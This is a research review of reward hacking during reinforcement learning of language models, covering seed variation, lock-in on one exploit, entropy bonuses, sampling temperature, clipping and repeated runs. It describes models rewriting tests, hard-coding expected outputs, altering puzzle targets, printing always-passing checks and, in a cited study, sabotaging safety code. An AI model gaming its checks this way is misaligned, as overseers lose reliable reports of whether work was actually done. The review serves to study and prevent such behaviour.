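Wrong solutions and hard-coded outputs both earn full reward when they pass. But a wrong solution passes the examples by luck and may fail on the next problem, while hard-coding the expected outputs works on almost any problem with visible examples. Wrong solutions were the more common way of passing at first, but hard-coding overtook them, probably because it earned more reward on average. This is ordinary convergence, and it shows that the most common way of passing at the start doesn't always win.

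The other 305 runs may contain more evidence of this kind. Models can write a harmful run_tests() in several ways, such as by leaving out checks or accepting any solution. Deng and colleagues saved the rollout text and plan to release the data. Sorting the hacks by method would show, without new training, whether the ten seeds of a recipe end with the same method.

### Ten seeds and three kinds of ending

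In a smaller experiment, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with ten seeds of one recipe, all to the same final step. Their paper, *HACKTRACE*, is mainly about a monitor that detects cheating in code, but these runs had no penalty from a monitor. The model saw one test for each short programming problem, while the other tests stayed hidden. It received a reward of 1 for passing the visible test, minus a small penalty for the length of its code. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.1.

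After 120 steps, the researchers tested each run on 60 problems:

| Label | Seeds | Passed the visible test | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 90–100% | 1.7% |
| Collapsed | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Alive and honest | 1 | 8.3% | 0% |

The last label is misleading. A run gets it if it passes the visible test on at least 5% of problems and the gap between the two pass rates is at most 30 percentage points. This run passed the visible test on five problems and solved none in full, so it was closer to the collapsed runs than to a run in which the model had learned to program honestly.

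The seed clearly affected whether this recipe produced a working hack, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often it does. Seven of the ten runs produced one, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 35% to 93%.

The length penalty may have contributed to the two collapses. If it also applies to failed attempts, groups in which every rollout fails still train the policy to write less code, because GRPO scales up even small differences in reward.

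Jiang and colleagues compare pass rates here, which can't distinguish one hack from another. For example, two of the seven hacking seeds might return the visible answer for every input while the other five check for the visible input first, and both methods would give the same pass rates.

### How earlier training chooses an exploit

Changing the starting policy while keeping the reward fixed can separate an exploit's head start in the policy from any advantage the objective gives it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) did this with a number puzzle like the one Ward and colleagues used. The model gets one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it returns both. It can solve the puzzle, change the numbers or the target, or rewrite the test.

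The researchers first trained eight models with GRPO alone. Only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and applied the same reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) that were hacks o4-mini had produced without being asked to cheat.

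Two of the models that had not learned to hack before, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, now hacked on more than 96% of problems in the final evaluation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model still hardly hacked, so the examples didn't make every model hack.

The most informative comparison is with a run whose fine-tuning data contained no hacks. In that run, Qwen2.5-7B solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly and never hacked during reinforcement learning, although rewriting the test would have earned full reward on the remaining 22% too. This resembles lock-in, except that the run stayed with an honest strategy instead of an exploit. Both runs used the same reward, so the objective alone can't explain why the other one hacked. The difference came from fewer than 200 fine-tuning examples.

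In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. In all three models, hacking began earlier when the data contained more hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended at a hacking rate of about 80% with all three shares, so the share of hacks mostly affected the timing. In Qwen2.5-3B, the run with 5% levelled off at about 19%, while the runs with more hacks reached roughly half, so the share also affected the final rate, at least within the length of these runs.

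#### Two models and two exploits

Khalifa and colleagues also classified the hacks of two models, which few other experiments have done. Qwen2.5-7B, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, rewrote the test in nearly all its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target and never rewrote the test. For example, when asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it calculated that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 is 175 and changed the target to 175.

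Both models could use either exploit. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples from o4-mini taught the larger model a particular way to cheat as well as a tendency to do so. This is plausible, since those examples included rewritten tests. But the models also differ in size, and the researchers trained all of the smaller model's weights but only a small add-on for the larger one. They don't report repeated seeds for either model. The experiment with 5%, 10% and 20% hacks also included the smaller model, so sorting its hacks by exploit there would give a cleaner comparison.

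The smaller model may be a case of lock-in. Changing the target probably gets a little less reward than rewriting the test, because the model still has to calculate the new target correctly. In the evaluation, the model never rewrote the test, even at a sampling temperature of 1. To tell whether it lost this exploit or never had it, we would need to know how often it rewrote the test early in training.

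Khalifa and colleagues infer mode collapse in the larger model from its hacking rate, which was 96% when it always chose the most likely token and 85% at a temperature of 1. This is weak evidence, because a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one response should behave almost the same in both settings. The smaller model came closer to that, with a hacking rate of about 60% in each. The breakdown by exploit is much better evidence that each model had settled into one way of hacking.

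A model that settles into one exploit in training can still use others. On HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, the larger model cheated by returning constants or expected outputs instead of rewriting the test. Such hacks made up 38% of its solutions that passed the visible tests, compared with 3% before any of this training. Someone who looked only at a log of exploits from the training environment would therefore have underestimated what the model could do elsewhere.

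### Leaving an exploit and coming back

Lock-in would matter less if policies often abandoned an exploit and later returned to the same loophole with a better method. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, describe something like this. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the function that tests their code. Training went through three phases:

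1. For about ten steps, many responses rewrote the tests. Most of these attempts failed, because the new tests contained checks that the model's own solution couldn't pass.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. From then on, they went back to rewriting the tests, but with print statements that always pass. At the end of training, Phi hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%.

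The models seem to have returned to hacking because honest solutions earned little reward. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly, although Llama still went back to hacking. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to the update at each step, trying limits from 50 down to 10 of the 256 rollouts. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. The limit changed only the competition from honest solutions, so this is good evidence that the competition affects when an exploit takes over.

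The rebound is weaker evidence against lock-in than it first appears. The models abandoned a method that had earned them almost nothing, so they weren't leaving a successful exploit. Rewriting the tests had also been common at the start, and fifteen steps of honest attempts may not have made it rare. The run by Lyu and colleagues in which the empty explanation replaced the claim of authority is a better example of a policy escaping a successful exploit.

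Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts taught the models what kind of output would pass, and that this later helped them hack. A simpler explanation is that print statements always worked, so training reinforced them as soon as a few responses used them.

Wu and Tang report the same three phases for five seeds of each model, so all ten runs went from tests with real checks to tests that only print. Luck therefore had little influence on which method the runs settled on, which fits an objective that favors a method that never fails. The result is weaker evidence about exploits with nearly equal rewards, where luck should matter more.

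### A testbed with 26 exploits

Researchers need an environment with many known exploits to measure how often chance determines which one a run settles into. The research group EleutherAI is building one called djinn. According to EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, djinn has about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker shows whether a solution is correct. The easiest exploit only requires a particular string in a comment. In one of the hardest, the submitted code changes its own test inputs to ones with known answers. Hints in the problem descriptions, written to look like specifications, logs or error messages, make it possible to work out each exploit.

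So far, reinforcement learning has produced too little hacking in djinn to study which exploit a run settles into. EleutherAI mostly trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many settings, including several attempts per problem and different mixtures of exploits. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one example run, the gap between the flawed and the secure reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of that gap came from honest but buggy solutions that passed an incomplete test.

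The researchers then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When instructed to hack, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's lower tendency to hack without instruction also slowed its hacking during reinforcement learning, and has moved on to training GPT-OSS.

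Learning one exploit seems to make GPT-OSS more likely to try others, so the first exploit could help the policy find a better one. In Qwen, the learning stays narrow, so the alternatives remain rare and the first exploit is more likely to keep its lead. Much of the published evidence on reward hacking in small models comes from the Qwen family, so it may overstate how often runs get stuck on one exploit.

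Djinn has a separate flawed checker for each exploit type, so the exploits mostly don't compete on the same problem, and a policy might learn several of them, each where it works. To test early chance directly, Djinn would need a combined checker that accepts, say, five exploits on every problem with equal reward. Researchers would first have to measure the exploits' starting rates, which would still differ. They could then run the same recipe with many seeds and record each exploit's share at every step. If different exploits dominated in different seeds, that would be strong evidence for chance, because the rewards would be equal by design.

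### What developers report from production runs

Developers of large models rarely repeat a full training run, and outsiders usually learn about an exploit only after it has spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains the best-documented recent case, a harmless one in which the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The Indian Express, which quotes the post at length, reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

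OpenAI traced the mentions of goblins to a personality setting called Nerdy, which asked for a playful, enthusiastic style. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. OpenAI then audited the reward used to train this personality. Among responses to the same problem, those with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than those without.

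This is a mild exploit, since the reward was supposed to measure playful style, not how often goblins were mentioned. It is also closer to RLHF than most of the other evidence, because the reward scored style instead of checking an answer. The company also described a feedback loop in which some of the playful responses that earned high rewards contained creature words, so these words became more common in the rollouts. Some rollouts then became fine-tuning data, which strengthened the habit.

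The audit is good evidence that the reward contributed, but it is less clear that the reward favoured the words themselves. Responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the words could have spread along with that style, like the emoji in the earlier example of a trait that didn't affect the reward. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in a few thousand responses and scoring them again, then doing the same with "wizard" or "robot". If the wizard and robot versions scored just as well as the originals, the reward would explain why the model became whimsical but not why it mentioned goblins in particular.

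Only new runs could show whether the model picked up that habit by chance. Later models had the habit too, but if their training data included text from earlier models, they aren't independent repetitions, because a habit that began by luck in one model could have passed to the next through that data. Recurrence across generations is therefore much weaker evidence against chance than recurrence across seeds.

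How narrow the habit was also depends on how exploits are counted. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The model may have had several exploits if each creature counts as one, but it had settled on a single exploit if all creature metaphors count together.

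Cases from programming are more serious but offer little evidence about competition between exploits. Khalifa and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which Claude models that had learned to hack programming tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. Comparing such models with others that hadn't learned to hack can show what hacking leads to, but finding out why a model learned one hack instead of another would require several runs with the same loopholes open and a count of each hack.

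According to the same summary, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a reasoning model learned more than one hack, including rewriting grading scripts and overriding the functions that verify its answers. Large training runs contain many kinds of task, and a hack that works on one may be impossible on another, so several exploits could persist in one run. Small experiments may settle into a single exploit partly because every problem in them has the same flaw.

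Developers also change the environment during training. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic post reporting that hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than people could filter or fix them. Each fix is an unplanned experiment, because it removes the reward for one exploit and leaves the others. If a second exploit spreads within a few steps of a fix, the policy was probably still sampling it. If nothing replaces the first, the policy may have stopped sampling the alternatives, or there may have been none. If developers published the share of rollouts that used each known exploit before and after every fix, they could learn a good deal about lock-in.

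## Entropy bonuses and higher sampling temperature

If a run loses exploits because the policy becomes too predictable, developers can reward randomness, sample at a higher temperature, or loosen the clipping that slows increases in the probability of rare tokens. Each of these can raise token entropy, but higher entropy doesn't guarantee less reward hacking or a wider range of exploits.

### What an entropy bonus rewards

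An entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$ can enter training through the reward, which becomes

$$r(x,y)-\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

The less likely the policy was to write a response, the larger the bonus. Averaged over responses, the bonus is $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$. The KL penalty, averaged in the same way, splits into two parts:

$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

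A KL penalty therefore already contains an entropy bonus. Its second term rewards text that is likely under the reference policy, which an entropy bonus alone does not do. Apart from a constant, an entropy bonus is a KL penalty towards a model that picks every token uniformly at random.

This changes which policy is optimal. With only an entropy bonus, a response's optimal probability is proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$ and doesn't depend on its starting probability. In the earlier example, exploit B scored 0.5 more than exploit A but started out ten times rarer. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the optimal policy used A about six times as often as B. With an entropy bonus of weight 1 instead, it would use B about 1.6 times as often as A, if each exploit is a single response.

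An entropy bonus can make both rare exploits and gibberish more likely. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{235}$ texts of 50 tokens, almost all of them meaningless, and the optimal policy gives each one the same probability as a sensible text with the same score. It also favours exploits that can be worded in many ways.

An entropy bonus summed over tokens also rewards longer replies. At a weight of 0.01, 200 extra tokens of padding with 0.5 nats each add 1 point to a reply's reward. Dividing the bonus by the number of tokens removes this incentive.

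Developers can also add the bonus to the loss, using the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position. The update then acts on the whole vocabulary, including tokens that no rollout contains. But it pushes a token at 0.01% probability about fifty times more weakly than one at 1%, based on the entropy gradient in the section on falling entropy. It also raises an exploit's first token no more than any other equally rare token.

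### Maximum-entropy training on summaries

Çağatan and Akgün (2025) ran the most direct test with learned reward models in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They used RLOO to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They divided the bonus by the length of the response and added it to the reward. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries.

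The experiments covered six entropy bonus weights from 0.01 to 0.5. In the table, "overoptimised" means the policy exploited the reward model instead of writing better summaries.

| Model | Bonus, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Bonus, lower learning rates | KL penalty, learning rate $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Overoptimised | Stable at $10^{-7}$ | Stable |
| 2.8B | Overoptimised | Overoptimised at $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$ | Stable |
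| 6.9B | Overoptimised | Stable at $10^{-7}$ | Stable |

At the highest learning rate, no bonus weight prevented overoptimisation. The 2.8B model failed to beat its fine-tuned starting point even with a learning rate twenty times lower than the one that worked with a KL penalty. The 1B model improved at $10^{-7}$, but it improved about as much with the bonus set to zero, so the improvement probably came from the low learning rate.

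The entropy term fell during the stable runs and rose during the overoptimised ones. High entropy was therefore a symptom of reward hacking in these experiments, whereas the lost-exploration account associates it with low entropy. Both can be true, because a policy may first drift into text that the reward model scores very inaccurately and then keep varying that text.

#### Why the bonus didn't hold the policy back

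Çağatan and Akgün explain the difference by what happens when the policy drifts. Suppose it starts writing garbled 50-token summaries, with an average surprise of 4 nats per token under the policy and 8 under the reference policy. A KL penalty of weight 0.05 subtracts 10 points from such a summary, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. A length-normalised entropy bonus of the same weight pushes the policy slightly further away, because it adds 0.2 points to the garbled summary but only 0.05 to a fluent one at 1 nat per token.

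Their measurements fit this explanation. In the runs with an entropy bonus, the policy updates grew larger over training, even in runs that looked healthy early on. Tightening the clipping limit from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001 didn't keep the 2.8B model from failing. With a KL penalty, the size of the updates stayed bounded.

They also reversed the sign of the bonus to reward the policy for being predictable. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the 1B model then trained stably with weights of 0.05 and 0.1, and the lower weight gave results competitive with the KL penalty. This casts doubt on the idea that extra entropy protects against reward hacking. But it doesn't prove that the bonus caused the original failure, since an entropy penalty might also stop a failure that would have happened with no entropy term. Reversing the sign didn't prevent the 2.8B model from failing at any weight they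 tried.

Each configuration had only one seed. The middle-sized model strangely did worst, and Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that they can't fully rule out luck. The 2.8B model failed with all six weights, which makes bad luck in sampling less likely. But those runs presumably shared a starting policy and a reward model, so one unusually weak reward model could explain all six failures. The experiments also cover only one task and an old family of models.

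#### The same objective without sampling

Çağatan and Akgün first examine Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which trains on a fixed set of preference pairs without a reference policy. They show that its objective can be derived from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning by adding length normalisation and a target margin between the preferred and rejected responses. SimPO often works well, but in their runs the 1B model overoptimised at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ whatever the margin.

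The SimPO paper suggests that the fixed data and the margin may partly substitute for a reference policy, which seems plausible. SimPO never rewards a response that the policy has just generated, so a reward model can't reinforce strange new text that the policy happens to produce. This restriction also makes SimPO poorly suited to finding exploits.

### An energy penalty that seems to disagree

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*) reduced reward hacking with a method they interpret as a form of entropy regularisation. If entropy regularisation is why the method worked, their result conflicts with the Pythia experiments.

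The method, EPPO, adds a penalty to PPO. A language model passes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, from layer to layer. The "energy" of a hidden state is the sum of the absolute values of those numbers, and the energy loss is how much that sum shrinks across the model's final layer, averaged over the tokens of a response. Miao and colleagues found that this loss grew during RLHF, and that it grew most in responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacks. EPPO's reward is

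$$\hat r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\eta\left|\Delta E_{\mathrm{SFT}}(x)-\Delta E_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(x)\right|$$

where $\Delta E_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the energy loss of the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, $\Delta E_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ is that of the current policy, and $\eta$ is the weight of the penalty.

EPPO was tested on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on dialogue and summarisation. For Llama3-8B, GPT-4 preferred EPPO's responses to those from PPO with a KL penalty in 46–59% of comparisons across four test sets, and preferred the PPO responses in 11–21%. The advantage was smaller for Mistral-7B and almost vanished on one test set (36% against 34%). Responses labelled as hacks largely disappeared under EPPO. PPO with a KL penalty also prevented most hacking, but improved response quality less.

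Miao and colleagues base the entropy interpretation on an upper limit they derive for the entropy of the model's output. They show that, below a certain threshold, more energy loss lowers this limit, and they conclude that EPPO stops entropy from dropping too far.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a high upper bound on entropy doesn't keep entropy high. The proof also assumes that the prompt completely determines the response. Under that assumption, the entropy in the bound measures how much responses differ between prompts, so even a policy with no randomness could score highly on it. An entropy bonus instead rewards randomness in the responses to a single prompt. A more basic problem is that one step of the proof treats a Dirac delta, a density with an infinite peak, as if it were never greater than 1.

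The two papers don't really conflict. EPPO penalises distance from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, measured by one internal number per response instead of token probabilities. This penalty anchors training to the starting model, whereas Çağatan and Akgün removed their anchor. In both papers, methods with such an anchor held back reward hacking. EPPO's success is therefore good evidence for its particular anchor, but weak evidence that randomness helps. Logging token entropy during EPPO training would be a simple way to check this interpretation.

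### What hotter sampling can reach

Temperature changes the rollouts without changing the reward. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the policy has two options for a token, at 99% and 1%, the split becomes about 95.5% to 4.5% at temperature 1.5 and about 91% to 9% at temperature 2. At 0.6, a common setting for generating answers, the rare option falls to about 0.05%.

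If an exploit only requires choosing the rare option, a model sampled at a higher temperature finds it several times as often. But a real vocabulary has many more than two options. Suppose the usual token has a probability of 98%, the first token of an exploit has 1%, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 1% equally.

| Temperature | Usual token | Exploit's token | All nonsensical tokens |
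|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 89% | 1.9% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 2.3% | 49% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.9% | 90% |

As the temperature rises, the exploit's token gains a little at first and then becomes rarer than it was originally. Real vocabularies have less uniform tails, so the numbers will differ, but the nonsensical tokens gain so much because there are so many of them. Dropping every token below a threshold, for example 0.1%, before raising the temperature can help. In the example, the exploit's token would then reach 4.5% at temperature 1.5. The cut-off would also remove any exploit that starts with a token below 0.1%.

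Exploits that need a long run of unlikely tokens are still too improbable to sample. Ten consecutive choices at 1% each have a combined probability of $10^{-20}$. If each choice is between two options, temperature 2 raises this to about $4\times10^{-11}$, which is about four billion times higher but still far too small for any training run.

A higher temperature also affects the rest of the response. Suppose an exploit needs one token with a probability of 1%, followed by 100 ordinary tokens at 99% each. At temperature 1, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.37%. At 1.5, the rare token becomes more likely, but the chance of sampling all 100 ordinary tokens falls to about 1%, and the probability of the whole sequence drops to about 0.05%. This example exaggerates the damage, since many departures from the usual wording are harmless, but a higher temperature can make a long exploit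 rarer. It also may not make padding more common, if padding depends on a series of choices between stopping and continuing that are already evenly balanced.

Incoherent text sampled at high temperature can do more harm with a reward model than with a test suite. Broken code fails the tests and earns no reward, so it only wastes rollouts. A reward model is trained mostly on readable responses and may overrate text unlike anything in its training data. If it gives garbled replies high scores, training on them could teach the policy an exploit that it might never have found at normal temperature.

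### Skywork's experiments

The company Skywork ran some of the most thorough tests of these settings, all with automatically checked rewards. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming.

He and colleagues compared sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 during training. At 0.6, entropy was either very low from the start or fell to nearly zero within about 100 steps, and learning slowed and then stalled. At 1.0, accuracy was lower early on but improved more in the end. They call 1.0 a high temperature, but it leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. This is a good reason not to lower the temperature below 1.0 during training. They tested nothing higher, so the result doesn't show whether 1.2 or 1.5 would help.

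With one update per batch, sample size had little effect on entropy, which followed much the same course with 16, 32 or 64 prompts per step and with 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt. Entropy didn't collapse in any of these runs, and the larger samples led to better test results. With four updates per batch, entropy collapsed quickly, and increasing the batch from 64 to 256 prompts didn't help.

The number of rollouts per step affects whether a rare exploit is sampled, even if entropy doesn't change. With 16 rollouts per prompt, 16 prompts give 256 rollouts per step and 64 prompts give 1,024. An exploit that the policy uses in 0.1% of rollouts appears at least once in about 23% of the smaller batches and 64% of the larger ones.

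#### A bonus that is hard to tune

He and colleagues also added an entropy bonus to the loss. In an early comparison, a weight of 0.005 prevented collapse and gave better test results than 0.001. They later tried five weights on a partly trained 7B model. With the smallest, 0.0001, entropy fell to zero. With the other four, from 0.0005 to 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model broke down, sooner with larger weights. These four included 0.005, the weight that had worked better in the early comparison.

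The training problems mattered just as much. With the weight fixed at 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another.

He and colleagues therefore adjusted the bonus's weight during training. They set a target of 0.2 nats for token entropy, raised the weight by 0.005 after each step with entropy below the target, and lowered it by the same amount after each step above it. The bonus applied only when entropy was at or below the target. In a run with four updates per batch, this prevented collapse and improved test results, although entropy remained unstable. They suspect that the bonus, which acts on the whole vocabulary, raised the probability of many unwanted tokens.

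In RLHF, a policy that flatters every user could meet such a target just by varying the compliments, without using a second exploit.

He and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty, because it pulled the policy back towards the reference and slowed progress on mathematics. That is reasonable with a reliable checker, but with a learned reward model it would remove the constraint that kept the Pythia runs stable. Their full recipe should therefore be tested before it is used for RLHF.

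### Looser clipping and entropy explosion

Another common way to keep entropy up is to raise only the upper clipping limit, typically from 1.2 to 1.28. This method, called "clip-higher", comes from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, counted the tokens that hit the clipping limit in the first ten steps of GRPO and found that most had low probabilities. This fits the earlier calculation, in which ordinary clipping slowed the growth of a rare token. In the paper's runs, raising the upper limit slowed or even reversed the fall in entropy.

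Clip-higher is more selective than an entropy bonus. It speeds up the growth of a rare token's probability only after the policy has sampled the token and the response has earned an above-average reward, so it can't reinforce an exploit that never appears in the rollouts. It also has practically no effect when each batch gets only one update. Once an exploit does appear, clip-higher should help it spread. That could let a better exploit displace an established one, but it would also help the first exploit take over sooner.

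The best upper limit varies. In He and colleagues' runs with four updates per batch, limits of 1.25 and 1.265 prevented collapse and improved results, while 1.28 made entropy rise sharply without improving results. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters had similar accuracy on a set of competition problems with limits of 1.26 (40.6%) and 1.28 (39.7%), but only 32.3% with 1.2.

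Other methods that aim to protect exploration can speed up entropy collapse. Some give larger advantages to tokens where the policy is uncertain, but Hao and colleagues point out that this makes entropy change faster in whichever direction it is already going. When they tested two such methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, entropy collapsed faster than under plain GRPO once it had started to fall. They propose giving less weight to tokens whose updates would change entropy too much.

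#### When entropy rises too far

Wu and colleagues call the opposite of entropy collapse "entropy explosion", in which the policy becomes so random that it stops learning efficiently. In their DAPO run with clip-higher, entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it stayed high and erratic, while accuracy levelled off.

The high entropy didn't reflect a wide range of approaches. Early in training, the highest-entropy tokens included words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often mark a change of direction. By step 200, formulaic words such as "so" and "let" had become more prominent among them, which suggests that the policy's reasoning had become more uniform.

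Most of the increase came from responses with negative advantages, which also kept entropy highest in experiments by Jin and colleagues. Updates on these responses shift probability from common tokens to the rest of the vocabulary, including tokens that aren't useful.

Their remedy replaces the group's mean reward with a quantile as the baseline. With pass-or-fail rewards and their usual setting of 0.4, it works as follows:

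- If at most 60% of a group passes, the baseline is 0. Passing responses get a positive advantage and failures get none.
- If more than 60% passes, the baseline is 1. Failures get a negative advantage and passing responses get none.

If 3 responses out of 16 pass, GRPO gives each pass an advantage of about 2.1 and each failure −0.5. The quantile baseline gives each pass about 2.6 and each failure zero, so the failures no longer push the policy towards random alternatives. In training with this baseline, about 80% of all responses had zero advantage.

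This kept entropy steadier and raised accuracy on the same competition problems from 39.7% to 48.2%. The share of problems solved within 16 attempts hardly changed (71.2% to 71.6%). The policy became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but there is little sign that it learned to solve new ones. By analogy, the method might help a policy learn an exploit it already samples without helping it find others. Nobody has tested that with a learned reward model, whose graded scores would also complicate the simple rule above.

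### Preventing exploits and discovering them

The evidence is against replacing a KL penalty with an entropy bonus to prevent exploits. Adding a small bonus to a KL penalty may be harmless, since the penalty still anchors the policy, but Çağatan and Akgün tested the bonus as a replacement. Higher temperatures and clip-higher have even less support as protection against exploits, because the experiments with them used checked answers and measured accuracy.

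More randomness doesn't correct the reward. If the reward model scores flattery one point higher than honesty, it does so at every sampling temperature. An entropy bonus large enough to outweigh that difference would also outweigh many of the differences between good and bad answers.

These studies offer no direct evidence about discovering exploits, because none of them counted the new exploits that a bonus, a higher temperature or looser clipping revealed. Çağatan and Akgün tracked reward, win rates and KL divergence. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 look for common hacking behaviours that they had described in advance, which could easily miss an unfamiliar exploit. The other three studies were about improving accuracy, not about hacks.

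A suitable experiment would plant perhaps ten biases in a reward model, chosen so that the policy exploits them at different rates before training. Researchers would train with several temperatures and bonus weights, using several seeds for each and the same total number of rollouts. For each run, they would count how many of the ten exploits appeared in the rollouts and how many became common. A higher temperature could easily make more exploits appear while still leaving only one common. Researchers should also record how many high-scoring responses were incoherent, because a run that produced varied but incoherent text might otherwise be mistaken for a success.

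Developers who only want to find flaws in the reward model can do so without training a policy on high-temperature samples. They can sample from the starting policy at several moderately raised temperatures, discard text to which the policy assigns extremely low probability at temperature 1, score the rest with the reward model and read the responses with surprisingly high scores. With no training, the policy can't learn a new exploit, and one exploit can't be reinforced until it crowds out the others. This search would still miss exploits that become likely only after some training, so it is worth repeating on later checkpoints.

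## Restarts, rollbacks and rewards for novelty

Training again from the same starting policy with a new random seed is the most direct way to look for exploits that one run missed. If runs of the same recipe can end in different exploits, each run is a random draw from the possible outcomes. A developer can then calculate how many runs it takes to find an exploit that occurs in a given fraction of runs, and estimate how often further runs would reveal a new one.

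### How many runs a search needs

If a run ends in a particular exploit with probability $q$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-q)^n$.

| Share of runs that end in the exploit | Chance that 10 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Deng et al. and Jiang et al. both used ten seeds per recipe, which is enough to find common final outcomes but not rare ones. A developer who also reads the rollouts during training will find more exploits than the table suggests, because some spread for a while before another replaces them.

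Nobody knows $q$ for an exploit they haven't seen, but the Good–Turing estimate doesn't require it. If $f_1$ exploits have each turned up in exactly one of $n$ runs, the chance that the next run shows a new exploit is about $f_1/n$.

Suppose 20 runs end in four exploits: 14 in flattery, 4 in padding, 1 in false confidence and 1 in invented references. Two exploits appeared only once, so the estimate is 2/20, or 10%.

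The reasoning behind it is short. An exploit with probability $q_k$ appears exactly once in $n$ runs with probability $nq_k(1-q_k)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all exploits and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n}=\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that a run shows an exploit that $n-1$ other runs all missed.

With only 20 runs, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 2% or 20%. The estimate also doesn't show whether there is one unseen exploit that would appear in 10% of runs or ten that would each appear in 1%. If all 20 runs had ended in flattery, the estimate would be zero, but other exploits could still account for up to about 14% of runs at 95% confidence.

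The estimate also depends on how the researcher groups exploits. If she counts false confidence and invented references as one exploit, "false authority", the counts become 14, 4 and 2. No exploit then appears exactly once, so the estimate drops from 10% to zero even though the runs are the same.

### What all the restarts have in common

The Good–Turing estimate applies only to further runs of the same recipe, with the same reference policy, prompts and reward model. Suppose the starting policy uses some exploit once in a billion responses. Twenty runs of 300 steps, with 256 rollouts per step, produce about 1.5 million responses. At the starting rate, the chance that any of them contains the exploit is about 0.15%. All 20 runs would probably miss it even if it scored twice as high as flattery, and the estimate would not show that they had missed anything.

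Training can bring such an exploit within reach by changing the policy. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that as a policy trains, it produces text increasingly unlike the reward model's training data, so the scores become extrapolations. But runs with the same starting point and reward will often drift in similar directions.

Changing the starting model is likely to reveal more than changing the seed. Khalifa and colleagues found that fewer than 200 bad fine-tuning examples could determine whether a model hacked, and a new seed seems unlikely to have had the same effect. But a different model may find exploits that the developer's own model would never find.

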